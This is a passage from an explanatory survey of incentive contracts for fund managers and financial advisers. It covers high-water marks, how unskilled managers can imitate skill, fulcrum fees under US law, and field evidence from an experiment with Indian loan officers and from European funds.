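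Even with this restraint, she may take very large risks. Drechsler (2010), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, gives a formula that includes Panageas and Westerfield's result as a special case. Suppose a risky asset returns 10 percentage points a year more than the interest rate, with a volatility of 20%, and that the manager's impatience, investors' withdrawals and the chance that the fund closes for outside reasons add up to 12.5 points a year more than the interest rate. She then behaves exactly as if she had square-root utility over the value of the fund. She borrows enough to invest five times that value in the risky asset, so a sudden 20% fall in the asset would wipe out the fund.

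The threat of dismissal restrains her much more. In Drechsler's model, the investor can dismiss her when the fund falls to some fraction of its peak. If this fraction is 80% and she would earn nothing afterwards, her investment at the peak under the formula drops from five times the fund's value to just the fund's value. She cuts it to 0.56 times the fund's value after a 10% loss and 0.29 times after a 15% loss, so that the fund never falls to 80% of its peak.

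This works only if dismissal would hurt her. If she can easily open another fund, or if the investor waits until most of the money is gone, she takes more risk after losses, because she is far from earning another fee and has little to lose. *The Downside of High Water Marks* (Ray, 2015) finds, in a large sample of hedge funds, that returns become more volatile as funds fall below their previous peaks.

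The models differ on the effect of a fixed management fee. In Drechsler's model, a higher fee makes the manager more careful because it makes her job more valuable, but in *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, it leads her to take more risk because it insures her against a bad year. An investor therefore can't assume that a larger fixed fee will make a manager more careful unless she would lose the fee by failing.

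### How to look skilled without skill

A long horizon also gives an investor more results from which to judge the manager, but those results can mislead if the manager controls her own risks. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that someone with no investment skill can imitate a skilled manager's record for years and earn a large part of the fees a skilled manager would.

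An unskilled manager could beat a benchmark by 10% in most years. Suppose the benchmark returns zero and she starts with 100. She finds an event with a one-in-eleven chance of happening during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, and sells 110 contracts that each pay 1 if it happens. At a fair price, these bring in 10, so she has 110, exactly enough to pay all the buyers. Ten times out of eleven, the event doesn't happen and she reports a gain of 10%. Otherwise she pays the buyers all 110 and the fund has nothing left.

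On average the investor neither gains nor loses before fees, since 110 × 10/11 = 100. But the chance of five good years in a row is (10/11)⁵, or 62%, and nothing in the reported returns of those five years distinguishes her from a manager who can earn the extra 10% reliably. Foster and Young calculate the chance that such an impostor will survive for various periods:

| Extra return imitated each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
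|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't help, because the manager can split the yearly gamble into daily ones with the same total chance of disaster. A modest record is the hardest to check, since more than half of impostors who imitate an extra 3% a year will still be in business after 20 years.

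In Foster and Young's main illustration, a man named Oz raises $100 million and charges 2% of assets plus 20% of returns above the interest rate. He sells contracts on an event with a 10% chance of happening each year. He can expect to earn over $19 million in the first five years, and has a 59% chance of closing the fund without being found out. Foster and Young doubt that real managers use anything so transparent, but they describe a more realistic version by Andrew Lo, in which a manager sells insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the American stock market over the next few months. A manager who does this may sincerely believe that she is skilled.

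Foster and Young prove that every contract without penalties has this weakness. If a skilled manager earns total fees of M by beating the benchmark by 10% for five years, an impostor can expect to earn at least 0.62M. The skilled manager's fund also ends up 1.61 times as large as the impostor's on average, so the impostor's fees are at least as large a share of the money the fund can be expected to produce as the skilled manager's are.

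### What penalties and postponed bonuses can't do

Postponing the bonus until the record is longer lowers an impostor's chance of being paid, but she still loses nothing if the gamble fails. Suppose a manager receives nothing for ten years and then 20% of whatever she has earned beyond the benchmark, which doubles in that time. An impostor who imitates an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of receiving nearly 14% of the fund's original value.

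The investor can also require the manager to keep some of her own money in the fund. This doesn't deter a risk-neutral impostor if the gambles are fair, because her stake neither gains nor loses on average. She may also be able to cancel her exposure by making the opposite trades elsewhere. For similar reasons, *Portfolio Performance and Agency* concludes that performance fees need restrictions on what the manager may trade.

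Penalties look more promising because they repair the basic flaw of the success-only bonus. The manager has to set the money aside in advance to make sure that she can pay. Suppose she must deposit 30 for a year and loses it if the fund collapses. The impostor has a one-in-eleven chance of losing 30 and a ten-in-eleven chance of earning her fee, so any fee below 3 will keep her out. But a skilled manager who can earn an extra 10% could have made 3 by investing the 30 herself, so a fee below 3 keeps her out too.

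The two minimum fees are equal whatever the size of the deposit, the length of the contract or the return that the impostor imitates. Foster and Young conclude that any penalty large enough to exclude risk-neutral impostors also excludes the skilled managers they imitate.

This result needs strong assumptions. A penalty can deter a risk-averse impostor, who fears losing the deposit, without deterring the skilled manager in the proof, who always succeeds and so never risks it. The deposit also costs a skilled manager less if she can use her skill only with a large fund or an employer's equipment. But real skilled managers have bad years, so penalties are costly for them too.

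In their 2010 paper, Foster and Young extend the conclusion to clawback, under which the investor recovers bonuses after a later loss. Neither clawback nor postponement stops the imitation unless the investor can also see what the manager holds. In an earlier paper, they warn that even seeing the manager's holdings is hard, because a manager can use derivatives to get around most measures of risk.

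The timing of pay may still be useful. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes long-term contracts in which when a manager is paid depends on her record so far. These are meant to remove her reason to take hidden risks, a more modest goal than telling at the outset whether she has any skill.

### Why gambling straightens a contract

If a manager can gamble freely, some contracts that look different give her the same expected pay. Suppose a risk-neutral manager receives 20% of any gain above 100 and can use fair bets to move the fund anywhere between 0 and 200. If the fund would have ended at 100, she earns nothing by leaving it there. If she bets everything on an even chance of 200, she earns 20 half the time, or 10 on average. From 50 she has a one-in-four chance of reaching 200, so she expects 5, and from 150 she expects 15. She would expect the same amounts from a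 contract that paid her 10% of the fund's final value.

In each case her expected bonus is a tenth of the fund's whole value. On average the investor is paying for a share of the whole fund, though he thinks he is paying only for gains, and his fund always ends at 0 or 200. He could have offered her a tenth of the final value at the same average cost, and she would have had no reason to gamble.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) generalise this in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*. Their agent can freely add any amount of risk to her results, provided that the average stays the same. Wherever her pay curves upwards, rising faster at higher results, she gambles between the two ends of the curve, and her average pay falls on the straight line between them. The principal might like an upward curve because it concentrates her reward on the best results, which are often the best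 evidence of hard work. Her gambling removes this advantage, so if she is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the best contract he can offer is one in which her pay rises in a straight line with her results.

Carroll also concludes that pay should rise in a straight line with the outcome, but his reason is that the principal does not know what actions the agent can take. Palomino and Prat credit a 1998 paper by Diamond with the related insight that the simplest contract is best when an agent can manipulate the outcome in several ways. In Palomino and Prat's own model, a bonus for reaching a target is still optimal because changing the risk eventually lowers the average return. A target bonus therefore makes more sense for a manager choosing among factories than for one who can trade financial options.

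If the agent is risk-averse, the principal can let her pay curve upwards to some extent as results improve. Barron and colleagues show that he only has to make sure that her utility from the pay doesn't curve upwards. Suppose her utility is the square root of her pay, and he pays her nothing for a result of 0, 1 for a result of 100 and 4 for a result of 200. Swapping a certain result of 100 for an even bet between 0 and 200 raises her average pay from 1 to 2, but her average utility stays at ½ × √4 = 1, so she has no reason to gamble.

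Pay that rises in a straight line with the fund's value still doesn't keep out people without skill. If the investor pays 1% of the fund's final value, an unskilled manager with a fund of 100 can expect 1 whether or not she gambles, while a skilled manager who adds 10% earns 1.1. The same problem arose earlier with the idle adviser who collects her safe pay.

### Reducing the stake instead of charging for losses

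A proportional scheme that also charged the manager for losses would solve this problem, since an unskilled manager would expect to earn nothing. But limited liability rules it out. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang 2011) shows how a principal can approximate such a scheme over a long relationship without ever asking the manager to pay.

The principal does this by adjusting both the adviser's pay and the amount she manages. Suppose the ideal contract would give her 10% of gains and charge her 10% of losses, and she loses 30 in the first year. She would owe 3, which she can't pay. Instead, the principal moves much of the fund into a safe asset and tracks what her strategy would have earned on the money he withdrew. He avoids further losses on that money if the strategy does badly, and lets her manage it again if the strategy does well for long enough, so he doesn't miss out on her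 skill for long.

The contract works by keeping two running totals small. One is the difference between what the manager has received and what the ideal contract would have paid on the money she managed. The other is the gain the principal has missed by withholding money from her. If both stay small compared with the length of the relationship, her incentives and his profit per period come close to those under the ideal contract.

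Chassang's guarantee doesn't depend on the pattern of returns over time. The principal doesn't need to know how skilled the manager is, how often good opportunities arise or whether her skill will last. This partly answers Foster and Young. The principal still can't tell from a short record whether a manager is an impostor, but over a long enough relationship he can limit how much an impostor costs him on average. Chassang's 2013 supplementary material extends the approach to people who discount the future and to managers who aren't fully rational.

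The scheme works better in financial markets than for most other kinds of advice. The principal has to know how the manager's choices would have turned out on money she wasn't managing. He can work this out from market prices, but nobody learns how a cancelled product would have done. He also needs many periods, and no single loss can be too large compared with the whole relationship. If an adviser makes only one recommendation, about one merger, the principal has no later stake to reduce.

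## How do advisers behave when the bonus changes?

The thresholds so far come from models in which an adviser cares about money and perhaps her reputation. Cole and colleagues tested similar predictions on 206 loan officers from Indian banks. They assigned the officers pay contracts at random and analysed 14,369 of their decisions on real loan applications. The officers mostly responded to pay in the direction theory predicts. But when a contract didn't penalise them for bad loans, they were still far more careful than someone who cared only about money would have been.

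### How the experiment worked

The applications were for small-business loans of US$3,000 to US$10,000 and came from a large Indian lender, which had already approved or rejected them. The researchers knew which approved borrowers had kept up their payments, so they could pay an officer straight after a session for results that a bank would have to wait months to see.

In each session, an officer judged six applications. Four came from borrowers who had repaid on schedule, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the lender had turned down. The officers didn't know this mix. According to the 2012 draft of the paper, the researchers counted the applicant the lender had turned down as a default when they calculated the officers' pay.

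The typical participant was 35 years old, had worked in banking for ten years and earned about 125 rupees (US$2.50) an hour. Everyone received 100 rupees for attending a session, plus whatever the contract paid. Officers could attend up to 15 sessions, and the contract could change from one session to the next, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions under different contracts.

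There were five contracts. The published article focuses on the first three in the table below and covers the two success-only bonuses in an appendix. The 2011 draft reports results for all five.

| Contract | Pay in rupees (success, failure, safe) | Recommendation threshold | Earned by approving all six | Earned by six correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (20, 0, 10) | 50% | 80 | 100 |
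| Penalty for default | (50, −100, 0) | 67% | 0 | 200 |
| Volume commission | (20, 20, 0) | None: approve everything | 120 | 80 |
| Small success-only bonus | (50, 0, 0) | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| Large success-only bonus | (100, 0, 0) | 0% | 400 | 400 |

The last two columns show how much an officer could gain by reading the files. Under the baseline, perfect judgement earned her only 20 rupees more per session than approving everything. Under the penalty contract it earned her 200 more, because an officer who approved all six would earn four bonuses and lose them all to two penalties. Under the other three contracts, reading the files couldn't earn her anything extra.

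None of the contracts matched the bank's interests exactly. Cole and colleagues put the bank's net interest margin at around 30%. If the bank gains 30 on every 100 repaid and loses 90 on every 100 in default, after recovering 10, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90/120, or 75%. In the 2011 draft, which assumes a lower interest rate of 12%, the cutoff is 88 to 90%. The penalty contract comes closest to either cutoff but is still a little too lenient.

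The sums at stake for the officers were tiny compared with the loans. The median loan was about 283,000 rupees, so a 100-rupee penalty was roughly 0.04% of what the bank would lose.

### What a penalty for default changed

Officers approved 72% of applications under the baseline and 69% under the penalty contract. Most of the improvement came from officers spotting more bad loans. Under the baseline, officers turned down 28% of the loans that had ended in default, compared with 39% under the penalty contract. After adjusting for the officers' age, rank and experience, Cole and colleagues estimate that the penalty contract made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had ended in default.

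That estimate is uncertain. It fell to about 6 points when the researchers instead allowed for all lasting differences between individual officers and between individual loans, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Each session included only one defaulted loan, so these comparisons rest on fewer than 3,000 decisions.

The effect on profit was more robust. Under the penalty contract, the average approved loan earned the bank US$149 to US$176 more than the US$693 it earned under the baseline. Profit per application, counting rejected applications as zero, rose by US$85 to US$115, but only the higher estimate is even weakly significant. The bonuses cost the bank little by comparison, since 50 rupees was worth about one dollar.

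Officers also examined the applications more closely, opening about 0.4 more sections of each file, when the average was about five. In some sessions, the researchers gave them 108 rupees, charged 3 rupees for each section beyond the basic details, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Average spending per file was 2.0 under the baseline and 3.2 under the penalty contract. Officers on the penalty contract also tended to avoid loans for which their colleagues' ratings varied widely.

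Even so, these loans were hard to judge. The officers were right 64% of the time, but they would have been right 67% of the time if they had approved every application, because four out of six borrowers repaid. Under the baseline, they earned about 79 rupees per session from their decisions and could have earned 80 by approving everything unread. They didn't improve with practice. But a bank cares more about avoiding a default than about approving one more good loan, so officers can raise its profits without being right more often.

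### What happened when officers were paid only for success

The penalty contract differs from the baseline in all three payments, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The small success-only bonus allows a cleaner test because it pays (50, 0, 0), the same as the penalty contract except that it has no penalty.

The 2011 draft compares each contract with the baseline. The estimates below allow for lasting differences between officers. "Bad applications" are those that ended in default or that the lender had turned down.

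| Contract | Change in approvals | Change in approvals of bad applications | Change in profit per approved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for default (50, −100, 0) | −1 point | −2 points | +US$180 |
| Volume commission (20, 20, 0) | +8 points | +9 points | −US$50 |
| Small success-only bonus (50, 0, 0) | +14 points | +17 points | −US$50 |
| Large success-only bonus (100, 0, 0) | +16 points | +20 points | −US$270 |

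Removing the penalty raised approvals by about 15 percentage points and approvals of bad applications by about 19 points. The average approved loan earned about US$230 less. Each figure is the difference between two estimates, and the profit figures are imprecise. Still, this is the most direct evidence in the experiment that bonuses need to include a penalty for failure.

The large success-only bonus reduced the bank's profits the most. In the 2011 draft, the average approved loan earned the bank only US$270, so the bonus eliminated roughly all of the profit. The published article calculates profits differently and reports a much higher average, so the loss may have been a smaller share of profits. Only about one decision in eight was made under either success-only bonus, so the results for these contracts are also less precise than those for the other three.

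The 2012 draft gives similar figures for approvals, with increases of 9 to 13.5 points under the small bonus and 12 to 15 under the large one. The officers approved slightly more when the bonus doubled, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The simple model predicts no increase, but officers' dislike of approving bad loans could explain one. If approving a bad loan felt as unpleasant as losing 50 rupees, an officer's threshold would be 50% under the small bonus and 33% under the large one.

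Average profits didn't clearly fall under the volume commission, although the introduction to the published article suggests they did. In the article's main comparison, the average approved loan earned between US$4 less and US$29 more than under the baseline, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. Profits did fall by US$166 per approved loan in the sessions where officers had to pay for information. The commission raised approvals of good and bad loans by similar amounts. Even a carelessly chosen loan was profitable on average in this experiment, so a bank could approve many more of them without losing money overall.

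### Why officers turned down loans they were paid to approve

Under the volume commission, officers earned bonuses only by approving loans, but they still turned down 16% of applications. They also read nearly as much of each file as under the baseline. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers cared about their careers or reputations.

Being careful cost the officers little, since turning down one application in six meant giving up about 20 rupees per session, or ten minutes' pay. An officer would reject a loan with an even chance of repayment only if they disliked approving a default more than losing 40 rupees, about 20 minutes' pay. An experienced banker might easily feel that strongly about approving a loan that looks bad, even in an experiment. A commission worth a month's salary might have overcome that reluctance, but the experiment didn't test one that large.

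The evidence is mixed on whether career concerns in particular kept the officers careful. In the published analysis, older officers, who have less of their careers left, looked at less information. But the 2011 draft reported that more experienced officers put in more effort. Officers from private banks, where good work probably leads to faster promotion, usually spent more on information than officers from state-owned banks. But the private-bank officers cut that spending sharply when they received a volume commission, so even if career concerns made them careful, those concerns didn't outweigh a badly designed bonus.

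Individual differences in effort were larger than the effect of any contract. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from the baseline to the penalty contract raised effort by an estimated 23%. Overconfident officers looked at less and risk-averse ones looked at more, but such traits were weak predictors of how officers responded to a change in pay. A bank might therefore gain as much from choosing careful officers as from designing their pay well, though it would still need a sensible pay scheme.

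### How bonuses distorted risk ratings

Before deciding on a loan, officers rated it on 15 measures of credit risk, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer loans. The ratings did not affect pay, and the researchers told officers that the staff running the sessions would never review their ratings. Officers therefore had no financial reason to misreport how risky they thought a loan was.

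Success-only bonuses raised loan officers' ratings of applications. In the 2011 draft, the small bonus raised ratings by 0.16 standard deviations and the large one by 0.30, or roughly 2.5 and 5 points on the 100-point scale. The increase was greatest for bad applications, at 0.29 and 0.45 standard deviations. These results account for lasting differences between officers and between loans.

The volume commission had a weaker effect. Ratings rose by about 0.15 standard deviations in the simpler comparison, but the increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for lasting differences among officers and among loans. The published introduction reports an increase of up to 0.3 for volume incentives, but that number seems to come from the drafts' results for success-only bonuses.

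Cole and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Officers who read less carefully may miss warning signs. They may worry about how it would look to approve a loan they had rated poorly, even if nobody is supposed to check. Or they may persuade themselves that a loan is safe because they want to approve it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the last would be the hardest for a bank to deal with, because the officer would believe her own advice.

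Inflated ratings make a bad bonus harder to detect, whatever causes the inflation. A bank that changes its pay scheme may see its loan officers approve more loans and rate them as safer, even though the loans are riskier. To discover this, the bank would need ratings from someone whose pay hadn't changed, or it would have to wait to see which loans default.

### What happened when the money came three months later

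In some sessions, officers had to wait three months for their bonuses. Delaying all three payments equally has the same effect as making them all smaller, so it shouldn't change an officer's threshold. But it gives her less reason to spend time or money on information, because she spends it now and receives the reward later.

The results roughly fit this. In sessions where officers paid for information, the penalty contract raised their spending by 0.8 to 1.2 rupees per file when they received their bonuses at once. The increase disappeared when they had to wait for their bonuses. The delay had less effect on their decisions. The immediate penalty contract lowered approvals by 5 to 6 points and the delayed one by about 2, though the difference could be due to chance.

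A three-month delay shouldn't matter so much to someone who is sure of being paid. Some officers may have been short of cash or doubted that they would be paid. Cole and colleagues note that in a real job, people may also worry that they will have left their employer before a payment is due. Postponing a bonus can therefore weaken the incentive a good contract gives people to work carefully.

Delaying payment may make a bad contract less harmful. Under the volume commission, the average approved loan earned US$166 less than under the baseline when officers were paid immediately, but only US$55 less when they had to wait. The evidence for this improvement is weak, and officers approved nearly as many loans as when they were paid immediately. None of the delayed contracts let the bank cancel a bonus if a loan later went wrong, so this part of the experiment tests only the effect of waiting.

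### What happened when officers had money to lose

The penalty contract had a loophole because an officer's total bonus for a session couldn't fall below zero, so she paid a penalty only out of bonuses from the same session. An officer who approved only one application would earn 50 rupees if the borrower repaid and nothing if he defaulted, the same as under a success-only bonus. If she had already approved one loan that was certain to be repaid, her threshold for the next would be 50%. The full 67% threshold applied only when she had at least two safe bonuses to lose.

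To close the loophole, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session and deducted any losses from it, an arrangement that resembles a clawback. The money was enough to cover the worst possible result, approving both bad applications and none of the good ones.

Giving officers 200 rupees that they could lose made only a modest difference. In sessions where officers paid for information, the penalty contract alone had reduced approvals by 5 to 6 points compared with the baseline, and with the 200 rupees the reduction was 7 to 8 points. Officers also spent a little more on information. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and profits were about the same. Oddly, the loans officers approved with the 200 rupees at stake had slightly lower average ratings than those they approved without it.

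One reason may be that most officers approved about four of the six applications, so they usually had other bonuses at risk. The result therefore doesn't show that limited liability is harmless. An adviser who makes one large recommendation a year has no other bonuses to lose, so a floor on pay could remove the penalty entirely.

### Does the bias last after the bonus has gone?

Chen and Gesche (2017), in *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving*, found that advisers don't always go back to giving good advice when a bad contract ends. Advisers in the study learned about three investments with different levels of risk and recommended one to a client who knew less. The researchers designed the riskiest so that only someone who enjoyed risk would choose it.

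Without a bonus, 4% of advisers recommended the riskiest investment. When Chen and Gesche offered a bonus for recommending it, about half did. The advisers kept the bonus however the investment turned out, so it was a volume commission on one product. Like the loan officers, many advisers passed up the bonus, but the effect was much larger than in the lending experiment, perhaps because the advisers had few professional habits to apply to three made-up investments.

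Chen and Gesche then asked the advisers for a second recommendation on the same investments, this time with no bonus. Advisers who had been offered a bonus the first time were almost six times as likely to recommend the riskiest investment as those who had not. They were also more likely to choose it for themselves, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to please someone. Chen and Gesche explain that people like to think of themselves as incorruptible, and an adviser who changed her recommendation once the bonus was gone would be admitting that the money had influenced her.

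The simple models don't include this kind of persistence. In them, an adviser's threshold changes as soon as the contract does. If the persistence also occurs outside the laboratory, a firm that abolishes a bad bonus may need someone else to review the advice its staff gave under it, because the same advisers might defend their old recommendations in good faith.

### Do people hold back when the money belongs to someone else?

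Concern for the client could restrain an adviser even if her contract doesn't. *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a large and varied group who made risky choices on behalf of others. Some had bonus contracts that rewarded risk, and others earned more if they outperformed someone else. Participants responded to these incentives without much apparent concern for the people whose money they were risking, although those with stronger social concerns held back more. The experiment suggests that a bonus can lead ordinary people to take risks at someone else's expense.

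People may be less careful with others' money even without a bonus. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016), the same researchers drew participants at random from the Danish population. Participants took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but made much the same choices for both when a gamble couldn't lose money. Someone who dislikes losses can be too cautious under a proportional scheme, so an adviser who feels her client's losses less keenly than her own may sometimes choose better for him than he would for himself. But feeling his losses less also removes one thing that might keep her from taking too much risk under a success-only bonus.

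*Risk Taking of Executives Under Different Incentive Contracts* (Lefebvre and Vieider, 2014) compared shares with share options. Participants played chief executives, and every risk they could take was bad for shareholders. Those with options took more risks than those with shares, as the theory predicts. But those with shares also took many bad risks, even though they lost money when the shareholders did. Lefebvre and Vieider attribute this to a taste for certain gambles, such as those with a small chance of a large gain. An adviser who shares in the losses has a reason to avoid a bad risk, but she may still take it if she likes the gamble.

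## What happened when US mutual funds had to share losses in their fees?

A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors and pays a company, its adviser, to choose the investments. An American fund may pay its adviser extra for good performance only if it also pays less for bad performance. When Congress imposed this rule in 1970, some funds already complied and others had to rewrite their contracts, so researchers could compare the two groups. The funds that had to rewrite their contracts took less risk afterwards. Later studies of performance fees are harder to interpret.

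Congress first restricted performance fees in 1940, when it stopped most advisers from taking a share of their clients' gains. A Senate report that year described such fees as "heads I win, tails you lose", a phrase that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American funds, later quoted. But the law exempted mutual funds. According to the SEC's *Performance Based Advisory Compensation* (1992), the industry had argued that performance fees gave advisers and investors a common interest, and that disclosing them was enough.

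In the late 1960s, the SEC gave Congress figures on 137 funds with performance fees. Of these, 48 paid a bonus with no penalty, and another 45 offered rewards much larger than the penalties. Congress responded by extending the ban on performance fees to mutual funds, with an exception for the fulcrum fee. Under this arrangement, the adviser earns a base fee when the fund exactly matches a suitable index, and the fee must increase and decrease "proportionately" with the fund's performance compared with that index (OpenJurist, *15 USC 80b5*). The exception was still in force in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

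Wealthy clients can still agree to bonus-only fees, on the grounds that they can look after themselves. This is one reason hedge funds can charge 20% of gains.

### How a fulcrum fee works

Elton, Gruber and Blake's *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (2001) gives an example in which the adviser earns 1% of the fund's assets for matching the index. The fee rises or falls by a tenth of the difference between the fund's return and the index's, up to a difference of four percentage points. The table compares this with a bonus-only fee that has the same base, rate and upper limit.

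| Fund's return minus the index's | Fulcrum fee | Bonus-only fee |
|---|---|---|
| −8 points | 0.60% | 1.00% |
| −4 points | 0.60% | 1.00% |
| −2 points | 0.80% | 1.00% |
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| +2 points | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| +4 points | 1.40% | 1.40% |
| +8 points | 1.40% | 1.40% |

Suppose the fund is level with the index and the adviser considers an even bet that would put it four points ahead or four points behind. The bet raises the adviser's average fee from 1% to 1.2% under the bonus-only fee, but leaves it at 1% under the fulcrum fee.

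Between its limits, the fulcrum fee is a proportional scheme, with results measured against an index. A shortfall of two points costs the adviser twice as much as a shortfall of one, so the fee differs from the equal-sized scheme, even though people often call it symmetric.

Limits on how far the fee can rise or fall weaken the effect of loss-sharing. An adviser whose fund is four points behind already earns the minimum fee of 0.6%. An even bet of four points would either bring the fund level, for a fee of 1%, or put it eight points behind, where the fee is still 0.6%. On average, the bet would raise the fee by 0.2 percentage points. An adviser whose fund is four points ahead already earns the maximum, so the same bet would lower the fee by 0.2 points on average, which gives the adviser a reason to play safe. Elton and colleagues found such limits in every fund they studied, set so that the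 total fee could never be negative.

The index comparison also ignores how much risk the fund takes. Suppose an adviser with no skill buys shares that rise and fall 20% more than the index. If the index returns six points more than cash, the fund beats it by 1.2 points and the fee goes up by 0.12. If the index returns six points less than cash, the fee goes down by 0.12. But shares return more than cash on average, so the adviser can expect a higher fee.

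### Why a penalty should help

Starks (1987), in *Performance Incentive Fees*, compared a symmetric contract with a bonus contract and found that the symmetric one better aligns the manager's interests with the investor's. The bonus contract encourages too much risk, for the reasons in the previous section. It also weakens the incentive to work, as Servaes and Sigurdsson (2020) note in summarising the argument in *The Costs and Benefits of Performance Fees in Mutual Funds*. In the example above, an adviser who expects to trail the index by three points can work hard and trail by only one. The fulcrum fee pays an extra 0.2% of assets for this improvement, while the bonus-only fee pays nothing extra.

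Starks assumes that people judge a portfolio only by its average return and its variance, which measures how widely returns spread around that average. Starks also compares contracts with the same base fee and rate. Under those terms, a bonus-only fee is never lower than a fulcrum fee and is sometimes higher, so it costs the investor more and gives worse incentives. A fund could offset the extra cost by lowering the base fee. Starks doesn't claim that the fulcrum fee removes the conflict completely.

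### What the funds that had to change did

Golec and Starks (2004), in *Performance fee contract change and mutual fund risk*, studied funds that the 1970 law forced to change their fees. They compared these with a random selection of funds that had no performance fee, and with funds that could keep their performance fees unchanged. The funds that had to change their fees altered their risk as theory predicted, and differently from both comparison groups. Servaes and Sigurdsson report that these were 35 growth funds that had paid their advisers lopsided performance fees, and that they reduced their risk.

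This is the best evidence that the shape of the fee itself affects risk, because the advisers didn't choose to change it. The comparison with other performance-fee funds helps rule out other causes, since anything that made all such funds more cautious at the time should also have affected those that kept their contracts.

The funds that had to change were those that had earlier chosen lopsided fees, so their advisers may have been bolder than others to begin with and may have reacted differently to the markets of the early 1970s. The new contracts also reduced the advisers' expected pay unless the base fee went up, so the effect of the penalty is hard to separate from the effect of lower pay.

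Golec and Starks also found that the affected funds lost shareholders and assets around the time of the change, while the other funds changed little or grew. Investors may have left because they had wanted a riskier fund. The withdrawals may also have contributed to the fall in risk, since managers who expect many withdrawals have a reason to hold more cash. The fall in risk doesn't show that investors were better off.

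### Funds that chose a fulcrum fee

Few American funds use performance fees now that these fees must include a penalty. Elton and colleagues found them at 108 of 6,716 stock and bond funds in 1999, though those 108 held about a tenth of all the assets. The five largest bonuses in the sample ranged from $11 million to $58 million, and the five largest penalties from $17 million to $120 million.

Elton and colleagues compared fulcrum-fee funds over the 1990s with similar funds that had no performance fee. After allowing for the kinds of shares and bonds each fund held, the fulcrum-fee funds outperformed the others by 0.084 percentage points a month, or about 1 point a year. Lower expenses explain a little under half of the difference, and better choice of investments explains the rest.

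Even so, the performance part of the advisers' fees averaged close to zero, at −0.006% of assets a year. Their funds tended to rise and fall about 5% less than their indexes, so they missed some of the gains when the market rose. Elton and colleagues find this puzzling, because an adviser could have raised its expected fee by holding riskier shares, and most evidently didn't make full use of this loophole.

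But the variance of the difference between the fund's return and its index's return was 37% higher than for similar funds with no performance fee. This doesn't contradict Golec and Starks, because they studied funds that moved from a lopsided fee to a symmetric one, while Elton and colleagues compared symmetric fees with flat ones. Under a flat fee, an adviser gains nothing directly from beating an index.

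The advisers also responded to the limits on their fees. Elton and colleagues studied stock funds whose fees depended on three years of performance, and ranked them halfway through that period. In the second half, variance around the index rose by 57% across all these funds. It roughly doubled among the fifth of funds furthest behind and rose by only a quarter among the fifth furthest ahead. The advisers who were behind had less left to lose, like a manager whose option is worthless.

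Elton, Gruber and Blake reach the same main conclusions in their 2003 article, and add that fulcrum fees are a useful marketing tool because they attract new money. That makes it harder to credit the fee for the better results. The fee may have made the advisers work harder, or skilled advisers may have chosen it to advertise their skill, and Elton and colleagues say they can't tell which.

### Could investors be better off with a bonus-only fee?

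Regulators should consider more than a fee's effect on risk if the fee can also show an adviser's skill. In *Fee Speech*, Das and Sundaram (2002) model how a fee affects which investments the adviser chooses, how adviser and investor divide the risk, and what the investor can learn about the adviser's ability. They find that, when all three effects are considered, investors are often better off with a bonus-style fee than with a fulcrum fee.

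A fee can reveal an adviser's ability. Suppose most advisers charge a flat 1%, and one offers to charge 0.5% plus a fifth of any return above the index. An adviser that expects to beat the index by four points can expect to earn 1.3%. An adviser that can only match the index would earn 0.5%, so it has no reason to make the same offer.

The signal is less reliable if an adviser can gamble. An unskilled adviser that takes an even bet to gain or lose eight points would also earn an average fee of 1.3%. A fulcrum fee with the same base and rate would remove the gain from gambling, because the adviser's average fee would be only 0.5%. But an adviser that lost the bet would owe the fund 1.1% of the fund's assets. If the total fee can't fall below zero, a fulcrum fee with a low base can't also have a high rate over a wide range of results.

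Models differ on whether bonus-only fees increase risk. In the 1999 version of *Fee Speech*, Das and Sundaram find that these fees lead to more risk than is good for investors, as Congress feared, but that investors may still be better off overall. In an earlier model, from *On the Regulation of Fee Structures in Mutual Funds*, bonus-only fees make funds less volatile. That model also predicts that if the law requires fulcrum fees and funds can't borrow to invest, advisers will choose a flat fee with no performance part. Fulcrum fees are rare in the United States, as this would suggest, though advisers may have other reasons to prefer a flat fee.

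### What bonus-only fees did in Europe

European rules allow bonus-only fees, so Servaes and Sigurdsson could study them directly. Their data cover share funds sold in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 2001 to 2011. A little over 7% of the funds charged performance fees, typically a fifth of the return above a target. Most of these fees were bonus-only.

After adjusting for risk, funds with performance fees returned about 0.50% a year less than other funds. More than half of the gap came from higher charges, because investors in these funds generally paid the performance fee on top of the same basic management fee as everyone else. Less able managers don't seem to explain the gap, because people who ran both kinds of fund at the same time did worse with the performance-fee funds.

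Much of the trouble came from the targets that funds had to beat to earn a bonus. Some funds paid a bonus whenever the return was above zero. If the market rose by 10% and such a fund rose by 8%, the adviser could collect a fifth of the 8% despite trailing the market. Funds with no target trailed funds without performance fees by nearly 2.5% a year. But most performance-fee funds had a market index as their only target, and Servaes and Sigurdsson found only weak evidence that these did worse than funds without performance fees.

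The American law requires both a penalty and a comparison with a suitable index or similar measure. The European results suggest that the comparison may do as much as the penalty to protect investors from paying for nothing. A rule requiring only the comparison would still let an adviser keep every bonus without sharing losses, but the adviser could not earn a bonus just because the market had risen.

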